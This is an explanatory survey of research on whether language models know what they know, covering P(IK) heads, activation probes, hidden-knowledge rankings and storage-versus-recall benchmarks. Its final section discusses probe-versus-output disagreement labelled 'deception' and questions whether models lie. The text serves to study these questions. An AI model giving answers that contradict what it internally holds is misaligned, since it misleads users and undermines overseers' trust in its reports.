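Errors are more common just above 0.5 than just below it because a tie of 15 to 15 counts as unknown. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, about 30% of the questions in that range get the wrong label. If 10% of a dataset's questions are in that range, about 3% of all its labels are wrong for this reason.

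This noise does limited harm in training, where the errors go in both directions and partly cancel out over many questions. It matters more in testing, where even a head that predicted every question's success rate exactly would have an AUROC below 1, because some of the labels used to score it are wrong.

### New tasks and added documents

Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of the head on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks. These are the AUROCs for their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters:

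| Test task | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on all tasks except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (supplying a missing word in a story) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The results are mainly of historical interest, since the models are from 2022 and had no instruction tuning. They show that a head's success on familiar questions is weak evidence of success on new ones. The head trained only on trivia gave uniformly low scores on LAMBADA. Its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5, and at a threshold of 0.5 it would have labelled almost everything as unknown. Much of the later version's improvement came from training on LAMBADA itself, but it also improved on GSM8K, which was in neither version's training data.

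The head also responded to information in the prompt. P(IK) was 18% for an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the head had been trained only on questions without articles. Across TriviaQA, adding a relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones.

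Extra text did not always raise the score. On GSM8K problems, P(IK) was higher after a correct hint than after one with faulty reasoning, and it fell after a hint written for a different problem. Faulty hints still misled the head to some extent.

Whether an answer in the prompt counts as the model's knowledge depends on what the label is for. Someone deciding whether to trust the next answer should count the article, because it makes a correct answer more likely, but someone studying which facts are stored in the model's weights should not. The head was trained to predict success with a given prompt, so a single score doesn't show whether the model would read the answer in the prompt or recall it from its weights. Sampling accuracy has the same limitation, because it also rises when the prompt supplies missing information, such as Wu and Xiao's definitions. A criterion for stored knowledge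 therefore has to specify a prompt that doesn't contain the answer.

### Predictors that leave the model unchanged

Because Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, some of what the head used may have come from that training. In 2025, Ni and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained a linear head together with LoRA modules, which are small sets of added weights. The modules still change the activations the head receives, but removing them restores the original model.

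The head was first trained on sampling agreement for more than 560,000 questions, which required no gold answers, and then on sampling accuracy for 1,000 questions. In the Australian example, the target would be 0.8 in the first stage and 0.2 in the second. The resulting head reached about 98% of the performance of heads trained on graded answers to the full set. Agreement therefore seems to provide most of the information needed to predict accuracy on these questions. However, a head trained only on the first stage would still estimate agreement, and would tend to give high scores to wrong answers that the model repeats across samples.

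A question-only probe adds nothing to the network. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took a model's average activations on questions it answered correctly and subtracted its average activations on questions it answered incorrectly. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a question's score is the position of its activations along that direction. The correctness labels came from greedy answers, so this probe estimates whether the model's greedy answer will be correct.

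They trained probes for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA and tested them on other datasets without retraining. For comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the question text, lists of numbers from a separate OpenAI model that represent its meaning. The classifier had no access to the activations of the model whose success it predicted. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models:

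| Test questions | Question-only probe | Text classifier | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

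On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. A good AUROC on the training dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe has learned anything about the model. The word-count baseline of Ghosh and colleagues also suggested this. On the four other datasets, which cover facts and simple arithmetic, the probe beat the classifier in 23 of 24 comparisons. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence that the text lacks.

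The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The activations may represent a general property, such as how common a question's subject is, in a form that carries over to new topics better than the embeddings do. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and most models probably know both birth years.

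A direction learned from maths can predict success on other maths problems, although one learned from trivia mostly does not transfer to them. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probes trained on MATH reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K for six of seven model settings, close to the results of probes trained on GSM8K itself. For the seventh, a DeepSeek reasoning model, the AUROC was 0.52.

The same study found that success was harder to predict when a model reasoned for longer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC on three maths datasets fell from 0.78 with little reasoning to 0.64 with a lot. About four-fifths of this fall came from AIME, which had only 30 test problems. With extensive reasoning, the model solved about 96% of AIME problems, so the AUROC there may depend on one or two mistakes. On MATH, the AUROC did not fall. The AMC, a competition for school students, provides better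 evidence, as the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on 2,975 problems. A plausible reason is that more of the outcome depends on reasoning that happens after the probe reads the activations.

Transfer also varies by model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far a correctness probe's accuracy exceeded the baseline of always choosing the more common label. On new datasets, a Llama model's probe kept 81% of this advantage, but the probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model fell below the baseline. Accuracy depends on the probe's threshold as well as its ranking, so a probe can fall below the baseline and still rank the new questions fairly well.

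Chen and colleagues use a method that needs no training, which avoids fitting a probe to one dataset. They ask the model whether it can answer a question and convert its activations at several layers and tokens into probabilities of "Yes". Their score, Internal Confidence, is a weighted average of these probabilities that gives the most weight to the last layer and token. For Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, the score had an AUROC of 0.65 on TriviaQA and 0.61 on SciQ, only moderately above chance. The probability at the last layer and token alone did equally well. The method needs no gold answers, but it depends on how the model responds to a question about its own abilities.

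### Self-knowledge or difficulty?

A predictor could do well by learning which questions are hard for everyone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* measured the difficulty of AMC problems by how hard students had found them and by how often a model solved them. Linear probes predicted difficulty for students with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's success rate with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. The probes' predictions of success identified the model's failures better than difficulty for students did.

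Noise accounts for some of the gap between these correlations. The researchers measured success from 50 answers per problem for the Qwen models but only five for GPT-OSS, and with five answers the standard error is 0.22 when the success rate is near 0.5. More importantly, a signal that differs from how hard humans find a problem need not be specific to one model, because different language models may fail on the same problems for reasons that do not apply to students.

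Self-knowledge can only help to predict behaviour that differs between models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) estimates how much such behaviour there is with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between one model's behaviour and the average of other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.72 and c is 0.90, the share is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. This is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could explain, because a model may have stable peculiarities that it has no information about.

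Kadavath and colleagues had looked for a model-specific signal by training P(IK) heads for two models, A and B. Both had 12 billion parameters and the same architecture, but they had learned from different mixtures of text. The researchers then selected the TriviaQA questions that only one of the two answered correctly:

| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
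| Average P(IK) from A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) from B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each head gave higher scores to the questions its own model got right, so the scores contain some information specific to that model. The differences are only 0.055 and 0.068, but even a perfect head would not give these questions scores of 1 and 0. If two models are each right half the time on a question, they will disagree about half the time by chance, and nothing in their activations before sampling could predict which one will succeed.

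In a second test, the researchers trained heads on models A and B to predict the success of both. Heads trained on A and on B predicted A's success equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. For B's success, the head trained on B did slightly better, at 0.872 against 0.846. Most of the predictive power therefore did not depend on training the head on the same model whose success it predicted.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They fine-tuned each model to predict either its own or the other model's correctness on MMLU questions. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. When the predictor couldn't see the answer, which makes the test a form of P(IK), neither model had a clear advantage in predicting its own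 success.

In one comparison, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen reached 78.2%. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate. Their similar accuracy could therefore mean that the two predictors are equally good or that neither is much use.

Xiao and colleagues also trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the records of eight models. It predicted the correctness of Llama3.1-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a predictor trained on that model alone. For Gemma3-27B, the figures were 0.865 and 0.811. These predictors saw the answers, and the general one had about eight times as many training examples as each specialized one. Still, the records of other models evidently help, which is expected if models tend to fail on the same questions.

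That overlap can also hide self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained question-only probes to predict each model's success from either its own activations or another model's. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a predictor given only the other model's results would be right about 80% of the time.

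To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on the model's own activations now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Their advantage was close to zero in the early layers and usually became clear between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network. The researchers consider this consistent with models gradually retrieving facts that each has stored differently. The probes had no such advantage on maths problems. Whether a model can solve a maths problem may depend more on features of the problem that any of the models can represent.

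The factual advantage was small. When Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to the comparison, Gemma's own activations gave an AUROC on TriviaQA that was 0.034 higher than the best other model's, averaged over layers. This gain was 6.8% of the gap between the best other model and a perfect score, so the gap was about 0.50, and the AUROCs were about 0.50 for the other model and 0.53 for Gemma. The same calculation for the other models and factual datasets gives AUROCs of only about 0.6 even at the best layers.

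The test also exaggerates the advantage. A probe on another model's activations can pick up signs of that model's own success. These signs help on the full dataset but are misleading on the selected questions, where the other model succeeds exactly when the target fails. The advantage therefore includes both what the target's own activations add and the harm done by the other model's signal. It is evidence that some model-specific information exists, but not a good measure of how much.

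*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) similarly found that, after controlling for clues in the questions, substantially less of the prediction came from the model than earlier work had reported.

A high AUROC for a P(IK) head or a question-only probe is thus mostly evidence that it recognizes the kinds of questions that similar models usually get right. The head or probe can still help decide when to trust an answer, since a question that is hard for most models is usually hard for the model being tested too. Its predictions are least reliable when that model knows something that similar models don't, or lacks something that they know.

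## Can a model hold an answer that it does not give?

A P(IK) head or a question-only probe gives each question a single score, which doesn't show which answer is right. An answer-level probe scores each candidate answer, so researchers can check whether it ranks the right answers to a question above the wrong ones. The probe can't use the question's difficulty to rank them, because difficulty is the same for every candidate. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues used such rankings to look for hidden knowledge.

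### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. They take the plausible answers to a question about the fact, including different wordings of the same answer, and pair each correct answer with each incorrect one. For any method that gives every answer a score,

K = (number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (number of pairs).

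K is 1 if every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and about 0.5 on average if the scores are random. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K is 1, and 0 otherwise. If one of 100 wrong answers scores above the only right answer, K is 0.99 but K* is 0. When a question has several phrasings, K is the average over them, and K* requires a perfect ranking for every phrasing.

K is close to an AUROC computed within one question, except that a tie counts as a failure instead of half a success. An AUROC over a whole dataset can also be high because answers to easy questions get higher scores than answers to hard ones. Suppose every answer to an easy question scores 0.9 and every answer to a hard one scores 0.1. If a larger share of the easy question's answers are right, the AUROC over both questions is above 0.5, but K is 0 for each question because all the answers to the same question are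 tied.

The same model can have a high K under one scoring method and a low K under another, and hidden knowledge is defined by comparing two kinds of method. External methods use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

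The researchers could not test every external score, so they chose three. The first is the probability of the answer, P(a | q). The second, P(a | q)^(1/n) for an answer of n tokens, keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because their probabilities are products of more factors. The third is P(True). They left out stated confidence because it did poorly in early tests.

### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. With two correct answers and four incorrect ones, there are eight pairs. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

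| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-normalized probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
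| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

By probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so three of the eight pairs are in the correct order. Normalizing for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which leaves two correct pairs. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranks above two, so K is 5/8. Only the probe orders all eight pairs correctly, which gives it a K* of 1.

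The perfect ranking depends on the probe scoring "Volvo" just 0.015 above "BMW Group". If the order of those two changed, K* would be 0. Like AUROC, K does not measure calibration. All six probe scores are below 0.5, so a researcher who used 0.5 as a threshold would reject both correct answers.

Some of the model's 1,000 sampled answers were "Volvo", but none were the gold answer, "Volvo Buses", so the researchers added it by hand. Without it, there would be four pairs, and K would be 3/4 for probability, 2/4 for normalized probability, 2/4 for P(True) and 4/4 for the probe. Adding it halves K for probability and normalized probability, which measure how likely the model is to generate an answer, but raises K for P(True) from 0.5 to 0.625.

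### The gap between the probe and the outputs

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. The researchers chose these four relations because each question has a single clear answer that is hard to guess. A person's spouse could be any of billions of people, whereas a question about a capital city has only about 200 possible answers.

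For each question, the researchers took the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1, and added the gold answer if the samples did not include it. They used a larger model from another family, Qwen2.5 14B, to label each answer as correct or incorrect. They estimated that exact matching would have found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation. They dropped about 8% of the questions because every sampled answer was correct, which left no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to rank.

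To train the linear probe, the researchers selected 2,000 other questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they used the greedy answer as a correct example and a wrong answer, sampled at a temperature of 2, as an incorrect one.

The probe had a higher average K than any of the three external scores in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and all the differences were statistically significant. The same was true of K*. The average relative gap in K was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For example, a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

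P(True) was the best external score in every combination, so the 40% compares the probe with P(True) and is weak evidence of how often the models give the right answer. Llama's gap is small mainly because its P(True) works well. The probe's lead over Llama's two scores based on the answer's own probability was considerably larger. Someone without access to Llama's activations can therefore still recover much of what it fails to generate by asking it to check a proposed answer.

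The comparison also favoured the probe, because its training data contained 4,000 labelled answers about the same four relations, while the external scores had no training. A weighted combination of the three external scores, fitted on those 4,000 answers, would still use only token probabilities and might rank answers better than P(True) alone. The 40% could therefore overstate the gap as the paper defines it. It could also understate the gap, because the researchers tried only a simple linear probe and a better internal score may exist.

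### What the probe's training assumes

Gekhman and colleagues deliberately trained the probe on questions with correct greedy answers. If they had labelled whatever the model generated, most correct examples would have come from questions it knew and most incorrect ones from questions it didn't. The probe could then have learned to recognize known questions, which wouldn't help it rank several answers to the same question. They avoided this by taking a correct and an incorrect answer from each question. They describe the risk but did not test whether other training data would have caused the problem.

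The method assumes that a model knows the answer to any question it answers correctly with greedy decoding. So the internal measure of knowledge depends on greedy correctness, one of the criteria it is supposed to improve on. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, though the choice of relations makes this less likely.

The probe's training data has a less obvious flaw. Every correct example was a greedy answer, and every incorrect one was sampled at a high temperature. A probe could separate the two groups fairly well just by detecting which answers the model assigns high probability. But such a probe would have ranked "BMW" first in the Volvo example, and across the test set it would not have ranked answers better than their own probabilities do. The flaw probably makes the probe worse at ranking, so it can't explain the result.

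The probe may also respond to something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and that false answers based on strong associations can produce hidden states much like those of true answers. The probe gave "BMW" a low score despite its strong association with "B58", but one example is weak evidence that the probe tracks truth. The experiment also lacks the comparison with other models' activations that Ashuach and colleagues used for question-only probes.

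### Right answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 64%, the samples did not include the gold answer itself, although for some of these questions they included another wording of it, as with "Volvo". For 9% of all questions, the probe scored the gold answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never generated it.

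They also counted cases under stricter conditions:

- none of the 1,000 samples was correct in any wording
- the model gave the gold answer a probability below 0.01
- K* was 1

On average, 7.2% of the questions met all three conditions. The probability condition can explain little of the drop from 9%, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 would almost certainly appear at least once in 1,000 samples. The drop probably comes from questions like the Volvo one, where the model gave another correct wording.

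Greedy correctness, sampling accuracy and even a rule that requires only one correct answer in 1,000 would all label these questions unknown. A criterion based on whether the probe ranks the gold answer first would label them known. No other threshold or number of samples could plausibly make the output-based criteria agree with the probe-based one.

Chance cannot explain the result if the probe treats all candidates alike. The models gave more than 200 distinct wrong answers to the average question about a person's spouse, and a random ranking of 200 wrong answers and one right answer would put the right answer first about 0.5% of the time.

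However, when all the samples are wrong, the gold answer is the only correct candidate and also the only one that comes from Wikidata instead of the model. Gold answers are tidy names, while sampled answers can be oddly worded or carry extra text. The correct examples in the probe's training data also exactly matched such names, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a temperature high enough to produce odd wording. A probe that had partly learned to recognize tidy names would tend to rank the gold answer first, whether or not the model had stored the fact.

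A matching control would add a wrong name that the model had never sampled, taken from the same database, and count how often the probe ranked it first. Gekhman and colleagues do not report such a test. Their appendix instead compares K with and without the gold answer. When no sampled answer was correct, the researchers set K and K* to 0, so adding a correct answer could only raise them. When answers were scored by probability, adding the gold answer never raised K* and sometimes lowered it, but this follows from choosing answers that the model almost never generates.

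The 7.2% also depends on the judge, because a single overlooked correct answer would wrongly place a question in this group. The researchers checked 540 answers that the judge had rejected and found no mistakes, but this result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%. With more than 200 rejected answers per question, that rate could mean about one overlooked correct answer per question. The true rate may be much lower, but the check is too small to tell.

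### Choosing among the samples

A probe that ranks answers well can also choose one. The researchers compared this with other ways of choosing from the 1,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Answer chosen | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| A random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
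| The most common sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| The most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| The sample with the highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| The same, with the gold answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| A correct sample whenever there is one | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing by probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, a relative improvement of 12%. Adding the gold answer to the candidates would raise accuracy to 32.0%, a relative improvement of about 52%, but this isn't possible in practice because it requires already knowing the answer. The paper describes the difference between these two improvements as a further 40% that remains out of reach. This figure is unrelated to the 40% gap in K.

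A larger gap in K does not necessarily mean a larger gain in accuracy. The probe improved accuracy by one percentage point for Gemma, which had the largest gap, and by 3.3 points for Llama, which had the smallest. The gap in K compares the probe with P(True) across all pairs, while the gain in accuracy compares the probe's top-ranked answer with greedy decoding.

The last row of the table shows the limits of the probe. The samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe chose a correct one for only 23.7%, about half of those. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct samples were guesses. A model that samples 1,000 names will sometimes produce the right one without having stored the fact, and its activations may then contain no sign that the name is correct.

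### Separating storage from recall by behaviour

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Nitay Calderon and colleagues look for stored facts without reading activations, so they can test commercial models. They compare how well a model does when the prompt resembles the text it probably learned a fact from and when the prompt is only a question. They tested 13 models on a benchmark they built from 2,150 Wikipedia facts.

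One fact in the benchmark is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. Two tasks test whether a model has encoded this fact. In one, the model continues the Wikipedia passage, which stops just before Paterson's name. In the other, the model answers a question that follows the passage and asks for the name.

Four questions, asked without the passage, test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask for the bassist's name, in different words. The other two reverse the question and ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians.

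The researchers sampled eight answers per task at a temperature of 1. A model passed a task if more than half of its gradable answers were correct, which is sampling accuracy with a threshold of 0.5. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four questions. The researchers ran the encoding tasks without "thinking" (text in which a model reasons before it answers) so that models could not work out the answer from other facts. They ran the four questions both with and without thinking.

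| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Encoded but not directly recalled | Encoded but not recalled even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 25.8% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 33.7% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 29.9% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 40.2% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 13.5% | 13.0% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that strong models have encoded nearly all of these facts and that most of their remaining errors are failures of recall. In their results, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% directly. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models had encoded far more facts, but the share of facts they had encoded but could not recall did not shrink in the same way.

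Rare facts seem to show the same pattern. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of about 21 points.

### One success or four

The two measures use different rules, and this alone can produce a large gap. Suppose a model passes every task, with or without the passage, 90% of the time, and its successes are independent. The chance of passing at least one of the two encoding tasks is

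1 − 0.1² = 0.99,

and the chance of passing all four questions is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

The model would seem to have encoded 99% of the facts and to know 66% of them, even though the passage made no difference. These numbers are close to the results for Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5. If the rules were swapped, so that encoding required both tasks and knowing required only one of the four questions, the same model would have encoded 81% of the facts and know 99.99% of them.

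In practice, successes are not independent, because a model that passes one task about a fact is more likely to pass another. If it always passed or failed all the tasks of one kind together, the rules would make no difference. Actual results fall between these two cases. Based on the published rates, GPT-5's average pass rate on a single encoding task could be anywhere from 78%, if successes are independent, to 95%, if they always coincide.

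The paper also reports that GPT-5 passed both questions in the original direction for 82.9% of its encoded facts, or about 79% of all facts. The pass rate for one such question is therefore between 79% and 89%. The two ranges overlap, so these rates alone do not show that the passage helps GPT-5 recall facts.

The rules could also exaggerate the difference between rare and popular facts. If successes were independent, Gemini-3-Pro's encoding rates would correspond to single-task pass rates of about 93% for popular facts and 77% for rare ones. A model that passed the four questions at those rates would know about 75% of the popular facts and 34% of the rare ones. A 5-point gap in encoding would become a 40-point gap in recall, even though storage and recall were equally affected. The observed gap in recall was only about half that size. Finding a small gap in encoding and a large gap in recall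 is therefore weak evidence that rare facts are stored but hard to recall.

GPT-5's results also depend heavily on whether the questions are asked in both directions. It passed the original questions for 82.9% of the encoded facts and the reversed ones for 74%. It passed all four questions for about 65% of these facts, compared with the 61% or so expected if success in one direction were independent of success in the other. Agreement between the two directions was only slightly above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.2.

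The larger models failed in both directions on 15% to 30% of the facts that counted as not known, and failed only when the question was reversed on 40% to 50% of them. A model that reliably names Paterson when asked for the bassist can therefore still count as not knowing the fact. Calling this a failure of recall is reasonable, but a researcher who used only the original questions would label many of these facts as known.

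Calderon and colleagues checked whether their results depend on the pass mark of 0.5. Strong models still encoded nearly all the facts at a mark of 0.99, which requires every gradable answer to be correct in at least one of the two tasks. Luck in sampling therefore does not explain the high encoding rates. However, the check did not vary the rule that passing one of the two tasks is enough for encoding.

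The same benchmark allows a fairer comparison. The encoding task that ends in a question consists of the passage followed by almost the same question used in one of the four knowledge tasks. Comparing the pass rates of these two tasks would measure the effect of the passage directly, and neither rule would be needed because each side has only one task.

### What the rules do not explain

Some of the evidence for a gap between storage and recall does not depend on the difference in rules. The researchers also turned all four questions into multiple choice and required a model to pass both versions in each direction. Almost all models did worse in the reversed direction with open questions, but with multiple choice, reversed questions were easier than the original ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The models could often recognize an answer they did not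 produce, which resembles the advantage of P(True) over answer probability in *Inside-Out*.

The evidence from thinking is harder to interpret. Models trained to think before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not know without thinking. Among facts they had not encoded, the share was at most about 20%. The researchers take this as a sign that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has already stored. However, the models were already close to knowing many of the encoded facts. Thinking has to fix only one answer if a model already passes three of the four questions, but all four if it fails every one. So some difference would appear even if "encoded" only meant "easier for this model".

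*Inside-Out* tests the probe strictly and the model's own answers leniently, the reverse of the Wikipedia study. A question belongs to the 7.2% only if the probe puts no pair out of order and the model never succeeds in 1,000 attempts. Differences in leniency therefore cannot have created that result. Its main weakness is still the answer that the researchers added by hand.

### Would the right prompt bring the answer out?

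Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that appears accessible only through activations may be stored facts that the right context can bring out. Three of the five authors, including Zorik Gekhman, also worked on *Inside-Out*, and they present this as a refinement of that earlier work.

The suggestion affects whether this knowledge counts as hidden, because the definition of hidden knowledge compares an internal score with every possible external score. The probability of "Volvo Buses" would still be an external score if a passage about the bus came before the question about the Volvo B58. If such probabilities ranked the answers as well as the probe does, the knowledge would no longer count as hidden, only as hard to reach with the question alone.

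The 1,000 samples cannot rule this out, because they all came from the same prompt, and a different prompt can change the answer, as it did for the capital of Toledo District. Gekhman and colleagues define K over all phrasings of a question but used only one, because sampling and judging so many answers takes a lot of computation. The probe's rankings might also no longer be perfect if the question were worded differently.

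The encoding results come from other models and other facts, so they do not settle the matter. A direct test would be to place a relevant passage before each question in the 7.2% and count how often the model then writes the gold answer.

Such a test would need to limit what the passage may contain, because a passage can narrow down the possible answers without stating the right one. If it mentions that the B58 carries passengers, a BMW engine becomes an unlikely subject, and a correct answer then comes partly from the passage. The Wikipedia passages apparently offer few clues that a weak model can use, since Gemma 3 1B passed an encoding task for only 14.3% of the facts. A stronger model could infer more from the same clues, so part of its 95% or 98% may come from good guesses based on context.

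## Does a probe measure the model or its own training?

Researchers train a probe on activations and labels, so it can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows. The activations represent the text of the question as well as any stored facts, and a probe may learn that questions about obscure people usually get wrong answers. It may also fit chance patterns in its training labels. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations has enough weights to separate almost any 2,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing the probe on new examples reveals this overfitting, but not reliance on a surface feature that the training and test questions share.

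Claims about probes also differ in strength, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. One claim is that correctness is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations. Another is that the model uses that information, so changing it would change the answer. A third is that the model knows the answer, which requires at least that something in the model favours the right answer over the alternatives.

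### Disagreement between probes and answers

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, were among the first to study directly why a probe and a model's own answers disagree. They used two models that are now old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and gave every question two possible answers. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions based on web searches, SciQ has science exam questions, and CREAK has true and false statements. The model's answer was the option it gave the higher probability. The probe was an answer-level probe on the last layer, trained on labelled examples from the same dataset. The table shows the percentage of questions that each method got right:

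| Dataset | Model | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The last column combines the probabilities from the model and the probe. A dash means that this did not improve on the probe.

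The paper's opening example is the question "Is Sting a police officer?" The model gave "yes" a high probability, perhaps because Sting sang in a band called The Police, while the probe favoured "no". What such a case means depends on how confident each side is. Liu and colleagues distinguish three types of disagreement, illustrated here with invented probabilities:

- Confabulation: the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, and the probe gives "no" 0.55. The model is confidently wrong, and the probe is almost undecided.
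- Deception: the model gives "yes" 0.95, and the probe gives "no" 0.95.
- Heterogeneity: the two do well on different questions. The probe might be confidently right about musicians where the model is undecided, and the model confidently right about chemistry where the probe is undecided.

In most disagreements, the model or the probe was uncertain. On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, in which the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. But the models' answers on CREAK were barely better than chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change the pattern. A model that confidently answers at random will be wrong about half the time, and a fairly good probe will be confidently right in some of those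 cases.

This weakens the reading that models "lie". To lie, a model would have to settle on one answer internally and give another. A probe that gives "no" a probability of only 0.55 has not found a settled answer. Even if the probe confidently contradicted the model's output, that would not be enough to show lying, because deception between people involves a view of what the other person thinks, and Liu and colleagues say that the models they studied show nothing of that kind.

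They attribute much of the probe's advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers. Calibration can't be the whole explanation, because with two options accuracy depends only on which one gets more than half the probability, so a more accurate probe has to choose differently on some questions.

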